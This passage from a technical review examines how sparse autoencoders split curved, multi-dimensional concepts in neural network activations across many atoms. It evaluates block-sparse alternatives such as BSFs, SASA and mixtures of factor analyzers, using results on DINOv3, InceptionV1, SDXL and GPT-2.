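If every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, one atom is enough for each. The SAE then learns the N most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary always learns more. For a curved concept, a second, tenth or hundredth atom may still reduce the loss. Suppose a curved concept occurs in 10% of activations, and its loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of atoms used for it. Going from 100 to 101 atoms reduces the total loss by about 0.00005. A new atom for a simple concept that occurs once in 100,000 activations reduces it by at most 0.00001, so the SAE reduces the loss more by dividing the common curve further.

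To see how this scales, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on each concept is proportional to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many concepts. Even a single curve can take up most of the atoms. In one simulation, the most common concept was a curve whose loss fell slowly, and all the others were simple directions. An SAE with 100 million atoms found only three million concepts, because about 97% of its atoms went to the curve.

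Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments give reason to doubt it. SAEs trained on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere could use 10,000 atoms without the loss levelling off. But when the length of the activations also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. Real concepts probably vary in strength too, so dividing them among more atoms may reduce the loss only slightly.

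This reassurance may not apply to every SAE design, since Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. A ReLU atom has a fixed threshold, so an atom that activates on a narrow arc of a small circle activates on a wider arc of a large one. This makes it hard for ReLU atoms to divide a ring whose radius varies. Whether a TopK atom with zero bias activates depends only on angle, so a TopK SAE could keep dividing such a ring when few atoms are allowed to be active at once.

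It's also hard to estimate α for real concepts. Michaud and colleagues ranked the atoms of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B by how often they fired, and found that frequency scaled as rank to the power of −0.57 to −0.74. They take this to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would give a negative α, between −0.43 and −0.26, and the harmless case would apply. Splitting and absorption also change how often atoms fire, so the slopes are a poor guide to how often concepts occur.

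If hundreds of atoms covered one ring, neighboring atoms would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such atoms in the Gemma SAEs and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor. In the 262,000-atom SAE they examined closely, those neighbors were never active on 250 million tokens, so they couldn't have been dividing a curve. An SAE for an image model had many more near-identical atoms, but these could be duplicates.

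The Gemma result is good evidence against extreme tiling of rings, but not against milder forms. It takes about 26 evenly spaced atoms on a ring for neighbors to reach a cosine of 0.97 and, by a rough calculation, around 10,000 on a sphere in six dimensions. The test could easily miss a concept divided among dozens of atoms, as Mistral's months are.

### Whether the geometry survives

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with good reconstructions must preserve the geometry, and that the problem is how the SAE organizes it. This is correct if the reconstruction is exact, because the code and the atoms together then determine the activation. It is less certain when an SAE explains 85% of the variance. The eight spokes, for instance, explained 95% of a circle's variance without keeping its shape. A curve that accounts for little of the overall variance could disappear from the reconstructions.

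The team also compared different SAEs using optimal transport, which matches two collections of features with the smallest total mismatch. Features from different SAEs matched poorly by direction, and only slightly better by their activity on random text. On inputs from a single concept, their activity matched well. This fits the idea that SAEs divide the same curve in different ways. But any two SAEs that reconstruct the curve well must have codes that change along it, so their activity would agree somewhat even if both divided it badly.

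Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts explain several earlier disappointments with SAEs, including that different training runs learn different atoms. If we rotate all eight atoms on a circle by 20 degrees, they reconstruct it equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't require two runs to learn the same ones. But each rotated atom would have a cosine of at least 0.92 with an atom from the first run. Paulo and Belrose required only 0.7, so they would have counted the directions as matching. Two runs could fail that test if one divided the circle among more atoms than the other, or if their encoder directions differed. Concepts with more dimensions could cause mismatches more easily. However, the unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues found responded mostly to surface patterns in the text, which aren't obviously curved concepts.

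The explanation is more convincing for steering, because Wurgaft and colleagues got much smoother changes by following the curve. But Bhalla and colleagues steered along curves they had found with labelled prompts, not with the groups of atoms their method recovered. It is not yet known whether those groups steer better than single atoms.

Their third example is that automatic explanations of atoms are often poor. A description of one fragment can miss the larger concept, as with the atoms for cold and heat. But curves can't explain why the explanations are about as good for atoms from randomly initialized networks as for atoms from trained ones.

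Some failures occur without curves. Most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested did badly on activations built only from single directions, and absorption can occur when "dog" and "labrador" are both straight lines. Even when curves are the cause, Bhalla and colleagues are too generous to call the result a mismatch with how people interpret SAEs "rather than a failure of the models themselves". Researchers train SAEs to separate a network's concepts, and an SAE only partly achieves this if researchers must reassemble the weekday ring from scattered atoms.

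## Dictionaries built from subspaces instead of single directions

Researchers can group the atoms from the start instead of reassembling the weekday ring from scattered atoms after training. The atoms in each group, or block, turn on or off together, and only a few blocks may be on for any given activation. The coefficients in an active block can take any values. Statisticians have studied this idea, known as block sparsity, since the 2000s.

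### One switch for several atoms

Suppose a block contains the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the plane of the ring. A day at angle θ then has the coefficients (cos θ, sin θ). This pair has length one for every day, so its length shows that a weekday is present and its direction shows which one. An SAE atom has only one coefficient to encode both facts.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call dictionaries of this kind block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). They start from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues proposed, and also assume that each manifold lies in its own subspace of b dimensions. The reconstruction is

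x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g,

where D_g contains the b atoms of block g and z_g contains their coefficients. With b = 1, this is an ordinary dictionary.

The sparsity penalty follows from a simple statistical model. Suppose each block is active with probability π, and the coefficients of an active block are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. If the activations also contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², the most probable code minimizes

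½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² ln[V(1 − π)/π].

This model contains no curves. A ring and a filled disk in the same plane both use one active block, so a BSF can find the plane, but nothing in the model favors a ring over a disk.

The choice of which blocks to activate depends only on the length of each block's coefficient vector. If we rotate the atoms within a block and rotate the coefficients to match, the individual coefficients change, but the vector's length and the reconstruction stay the same. The unit of analysis is therefore the subspace, and the particular atoms that span it are arbitrary.

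### Three block-sparse designs

Fel and colleagues tested three ways to compute the code:

- **Vanilla:** z = Π_k(xW + c)
- **Grassmannian:** z = Π_k(γxDᵀ)
- **Group lasso:** z = sh_θ(xW + c)

Here Π_k keeps the k blocks with the greatest length and sets the others to zero. The vanilla design learns its encoder weights W and offset c separately from the atoms. The Grassmannian design uses the atoms themselves as the encoder, apart from a single scaling factor γ, and requires the atoms in each block to be perpendicular and have length one. The group lasso design has no fixed k. It shortens each block by a learned threshold θ,

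sh_θ(z_g) = max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0) z_g,

and training adds a penalty on the sum of the blocks' lengths.

For example, suppose three blocks have the scores (3, 4), (0, −2) and (1, 1), with lengths of 5, 2 and 1.4. With k = 1, only (3, 4) remains. With a group lasso threshold of 1.5, the scores become (2.1, 2.8), (0, −0.5) and (0, 0). The group lasso therefore shrinks coefficients, as an L1 penalty does, but keeps their direction within the block.

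None of the three designs uses a ReLU, so coefficients can be negative. If they couldn't be, the block with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) could represent only the quarter of the ring from 0 to 90 degrees. In general, non-negative coefficients restrict a block to a cone within its subspace.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first trained BSFs on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum, without noise, of points from four of 128 shapes. Half the shapes were line segments, and the other half were curved shapes or flat disks of the kinds Bhalla and colleagues had used. For each shape, Fel and colleagues chose the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence, then measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution that block explained.

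The three designs averaged an R² of 0.93 to 0.97. A least-squares fit that was given the shapes present and their subspaces reached 0.99. A TopK SAE reached only about 0.53, even though Fel and colleagues chose well-fitting atoms for each shape, as many as the shape had dimensions.

The data closely matched the method's assumptions, because every activation was a sum of a few points from low-dimensional subspaces. The test therefore shows that training can find blocks where they exist, but not whether real networks have them.

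Jerpelea and Ananthram, who were not involved in developing BSFs, tested the Grassmannian design on similar data and got a lower score of 0.77. This was still much better than the 0.36 for single SAE atoms. Unlike the scores for SAE atoms grouped after training, it didn't fall when some shapes tended to occur together. The difference between the two BSF results may come partly from tuning, because Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings, while Jerpelea and Ananthram mostly used blocks of three atoms.

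Some of the shapes had also split between two blocks. The shapes that split varied across ten training runs, and every shape had a single block in at least one run. Shapes still split when there were as many blocks as shapes, and every shape split when eight blocks could be active instead of four. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular directions of the same shape, whereas SAE atoms tend to cover different regions of a shape.

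To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram allowed only the longer of two blocks to be active on an input if the blocks share enough directions. A block that is repeatedly the longer one can eventually exclude the other permanently. On data with correlated shapes, this rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

### Counting the bits

Reconstruction error can't tell us how large blocks should be, because larger blocks always reduce it. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to within a permitted error. It has four parts:

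total bits = active blocks + coefficients + leftover error + share of the dictionary.

Listing which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from G. A coefficient with variance σ² takes ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the permitted squared error, so a coefficient whose variance is 15 times δ takes two bits. The same formula gives the number of bits needed to correct the leftover error. The bits needed to describe the dictionary itself are spread over all the activations it describes.

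Listing blocks takes fewer bits than listing their atoms separately. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes 148 bits. If each block has three atoms, choosing the same number of atoms individually, 48 of 12,288, takes 449 bits.

Fel and colleagues chose how much error to allow by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a newer version of the image model in earlier sections, more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until explained variance fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation got worse below about 0.9. So they allowed 20% error in the main comparison. This may be too lenient, because rounding probably spreads its error more evenly across directions than a dictionary does. In GPT-2, SAE errors did more damage than evenly spread noise of the same size.

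For the Grassmannian design, blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and every number of active blocks tested. But the main comparison kept both numbers fixed while changing the block size, so the single-direction version had fewer atoms and fewer active coefficients. Listing the active units took the same number of bits in each case, so the larger blocks must have shortened the description by leaving less error to correct, not through the saving shown in the previous example.

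A better test would compare the best SAE at any setting with the best BSF at any setting. The single-direction version of the Grassmannian design is also an unusual SAE, because its encoder and decoder share weights. In the vanilla design, where those weights can differ, the best block size was one, two or three, so single directions sometimes worked best. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and consider the general trend more reliable than any particular block size.

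### How many dimensions a concept uses

Fel and colleagues then gave each block up to 16 atoms and measured how many dimensions it used. Their main measure, stable rank, is the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. It is 1 if the coefficients vary along a single line and 16 if they vary equally in all 16 dimensions. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three. In the Goodfire post *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

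In the same experiments, effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian designs, much higher than the stable rank. The two results are compatible because a stable rank of three can mean that one direction dominates while many weaker ones still matter. For example, a block with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.15 along each of the other 15 has a stable rank of 3.25 but an effective rank of 12.

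A block with three dimensions also doesn't have to contain a three-dimensional concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had combined up to three separate line segments. The finding about DINOv3 is good evidence that its blocks don't need all 16 dimensions equally, but much weaker evidence about how many dimensions a concept has.

### Curves, shadows and pretzels

The best-known result from BSFs concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Liv Gorton later used SAEs to find atoms for many of the orientations these neurons didn't cover. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on the same network and found a single block that was active for curves at every orientation.

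As a curve rotated through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traced a closed loop. This loop is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per rotation, and the first three contained 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second wave has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, which fits an earlier observation that some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations.

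Noise doesn't explain the second and third waves. When Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the first wave with random noise of the same size, each of these waves had only about 0.04% of the variance. But any set of neurons with narrow responses would produce such waves. For example, many neurons could be evenly spaced around the circle, each responding as the cosine of the distance from its preferred angle, with negative values set to zero. The first wave would then have 84% of the variance and the second would have 15%. Narrower responses would add a third wave. The extra waves may therefore be another description of the neurons' narrow responses.

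For the same reason, Fel and colleagues go too far in calling the many SAE atoms an artifact of the method and "not a property of the network". Different neurons in the network also respond to different orientations, and the next layer takes their outputs as input. The block's much more compact description is useful, but this experiment doesn't establish that the network processes orientation as one unit.

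To find blocks that tracked lighting in DINOv3, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a moving simulated sun and ranked the blocks by how closely they followed the changes. The length of one block's coefficient vector tracked the amount of sunlight on the object, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve models, which suggests that they represent lighting rather than particular objects. Fel and colleagues expect an SAE to split lighting among many atoms, but they don't report running the same search on an SAE. Because the length is a single number, one SAE atom might also have tracked sunlight.

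Single blocks also detected classes of objects better than single SAE atoms did. This comparison favored blocks, because Fel and colleagues used the class labels to choose the best direction within each block, while an SAE atom has only one direction.

Fel and colleagues intervened only on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel, a hat, a man or a cup of coffee, then set the matching block to different values while the model produced the image. They chose these values by fitting a flexible grid to the points the block normally occupies. Nearby points gave similar images, such as hats with similar brims or pretzels with similar twists.

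The block evidently affects the image, but the experiment doesn't show that steering with blocks is better than steering with single directions. The prompt already asked for a pretzel, so other changes of the same size might also have produced a range of plausible pretzels. Fel and colleagues don't report image quality scores or compare the block with SAE atoms or random subspaces.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP. Removing or adding blocks changed how the models represented the matching features. But most features were spread over several blocks rather than contained in one, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect. They describe these experiments only briefly.

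### Groups of atoms in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language. The most direct evidence comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who designed a similar method, Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA), for language models. SASA also keeps the groups with the greatest length, but it adds a penalty on the number of dimensions each group uses:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖D_g E_g‖_*.

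E_g is the encoder for group g, and D_g E_g is the map from an activation to that group's contribution. ‖·‖_* is the sum of the map's singular values, which measure how strongly the map scales each dimension. A group that reproduces a ring well has two singular values near 1, so its penalty is about 2λ. If two groups each reproduce half the ring, each still needs two dimensions, so the total penalty rises to about 4λ.

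Dalili and Mahdavi consider a single concept spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, with one active group. They prove that the best solution assigns the whole concept to one group if that group has enough atoms and λ is not too large. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, they proved instead that adding atoms keeps lowering the loss. The group result concerns the lowest possible loss, so training could still end in a worse solution.

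They also argue that SASA needs less training data, since an SAE needs examples for every atom it uses to cover the concept. Their guarantee for SASA requires a number of examples proportional to (t/ε)², where t is the length of the activations and ε is the permitted error. For an SAE with one active atom, their lower bound on the number of examples grows slightly faster than (t/ε)^(d−1), where d is the concept's number of dimensions. A ring has d = 2, so the SAE's lower bound grows more slowly than the number in SASA's guarantee. The theory therefore predicts a clear advantage for SASA only when a concept has about four or more dimensions.

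With half the training data, SASA explained about as much variance as existing SAEs, or more. On Mistral 7B, it explained 98.6% of the variance after 500 million tokens, compared with 96.7% for an existing SAE trained on a billion. On GPT-2 small, SASA explained 98.8% and the SAE explained 99.1%. The existing SAEs came from other teams, so differences in training could account for some of these results.

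Dalili and Mahdavi also trained several dictionary designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data and number of tokens for each. Absorption is the average rate on a test of whether atoms for first letters miss some words that start with those letters, and interpretability is the score for automatic explanations.

| Design | Absorption | Interpretability | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 0.046 | 0.833 | 0.989 |
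| TopK | 0.114 | 0.831 | 0.993 |
| BatchTopK | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.993 |
| JumpReLU | 0.553 | 0.698 | 1.000 |

SASA reduced absorption considerably, but its groups were no easier to explain than the atoms of a TopK SAE. Absorption may have fallen partly because a group can contain both a general feature and a specific one. A group whose subspace contains both "starts with S" and "short" could stay active for both without separating them.

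In Dalili and Mahdavi's main example, one group of six atoms in GPT-2 was active for days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues had found 35 SAE atoms for these, in three separate clusters. PCA on the group of six separated the four types of time and showed the seasons in the right order. But six atoms span at most six dimensions, and Dalili and Mahdavi found that it takes 14 to explain 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations for time concepts. The group may therefore detect time broadly but leave out much of the detail. Whether one broad group is better than three separate clusters depends on whether the network handles these types of time together, which Dalili and Mahdavi didn't test.

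### Regions, sequences and neighbors

Other methods make different assumptions about how activations are built. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, assumes that each activation comes from one region:

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise,

where c is the region, μ_c is its center and the columns of W_c are the few directions in which activations vary within it. This resembles a BSF with one active block, except that each region has its own center and need not lie around zero.

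Fel and colleagues found that MFA had an R² of 0.38 on their artificial shapes. A low score is to be expected, because a mixture would need a separate region for each combination of shapes, and there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four of 128. SpaDE has the same problem. When Fel and colleagues kept MFA's learned subspaces but added several together, R² rose to 0.88. They present this as a practical fix without a coherent statistical model behind it. The test is weak evidence against MFA in language models, since concepts in real text don't combine at random, and a fairly small number of regions may cover most activations.

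SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to find manifolds in language models, is closer to a BSF. As Fel and colleagues describe it, SMixAE has many units called experts, each with a few dimensions, and activates those with the greatest length. It scored 0.71 on their shapes, and 0.85 after they removed a ReLU-like step and selected a fixed number of experts for each activation instead of sharing one limit across a batch. This supports their case against ReLU, although they made both changes together.

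Matching-pursuit SAEs keep one direction per atom but replace the one-pass encoder with an iterative one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an encoder that picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. The remainder is always perpendicular to the atom just chosen and, in practice, nearly perpendicular to all earlier ones. This suits hierarchies in which broad and narrow concepts point in perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap.

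The procedure splits a ring across several atoms. With eight evenly spaced atoms, it first picks the one nearest to the activation, then a perpendicular one that accounts for the remainder. These two steps reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the chosen atoms change from one part of the ring to the next. These SAEs also recovered known features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests.

Another approach is to penalize an SAE when similar activations get different scores. Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, did this for a model of brain scans by adding

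λ Σ w_ij ‖a_i − a_j‖²

to the loss. The sum runs over pairs of neighboring activations, w_ij is larger for closer pairs, and a_i contains the encoder's scores for activation i before TopK selects the highest. Their aim was to prevent atoms from never being active. Of 1,536 atoms, 161 were active on at least one scan, compared with only 23 without the penalty. The strength of each atom's activity was also more consistent between two groups of patients, with a correlation of 0.97 instead of 0.74.

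The penalty is less geometric than it seems because the scores are a linear function of the activation. Since a_i − a_j = W_enc(x_i − x_j), the penalty shrinks the encoder's weights, mostly along the directions in which neighbors differ. It doesn't discourage an SAE from dividing a ring among eight atoms, because their scores already change smoothly from point to point around the ring.

Researchers can also choose which distances the code should preserve. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* penalizes differences between distances in the code and distances in a reference, which can be the original data or any other arrangement of the same points. Its experiments, which use two-dimensional codes instead of sparse dictionaries, show that one method can produce quite different shapes from the same data, depending on the reference. A ring in such a code could therefore come from the researcher's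 choice of reference.

### Choosing the size of a block

All the block designs require choosing the number of atoms per block. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) tried blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 atoms on models that predict driving scenes. Its standard dictionary used 1,024 blocks of four so that every model would have a dictionary of the same size, although 512 blocks worked better for one of them. A choice like this is reasonable for comparing models, but it means the number of dimensions per block is partly a matter of convenience.

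Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three atoms, but the larger blocks were selected too often because they tend to have greater lengths. When the researchers corrected for size, single atoms were selected too often instead. They calculated that a good assignment of shapes to blocks would have given a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training didn't find it because once a shape had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would have raised the loss for a long time.

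SASA's penalty on dimensions is one way around this, since each group can use fewer dimensions than it has atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder (a related probabilistic model) and estimates the number of dimensions from the data. Its theory covers data on a union of manifolds, where each point lies on one manifold, so it doesn't directly apply to activations that add together points from several.

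### What can go wrong inside a block

Even when a block is the right size, researchers still have to find the curve inside it. Fel and colleagues use PCA to view the shape after training, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that they often rely on manual inspection. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the advantage of blocks with a helix, which one block of three atoms can reconstruct, but the same block could also reconstruct any other shape in those three dimensions. Finding the curve is easier than with an SAE, because the researcher doesn't have to work out which atoms belong together.

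More seriously, a block may combine separate concepts. In the earlier example, the network's first coordinate tracks "red" and its second tracks "triangle". A block with two atoms reconstructs (3, 4), (3, 0) and (0, 4) exactly, using one active block for each. Two separate blocks would also be exact, but both would have to be active for (3, 4). Block sparsity therefore favors combining the two properties even though they are independent, and a BSF can do this without the third atom that an SAE would need.

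SASA's penalty doesn't prevent this. "Red" and "triangle" each need one dimension, so the penalty for the two is about 2λ whether or not they share a group, and the limit on active groups favors sharing. Any rotation of the atoms within a group is equally good, so the group doesn't show which directions are "red" and "triangle".

Researchers could check for such combinations with the scores Engels and colleagues developed to test whether a feature can be split into simpler ones. Applying these scores to the blocks in DINOv3 would help show how many of each block's two to four dimensions belong to a single concept.
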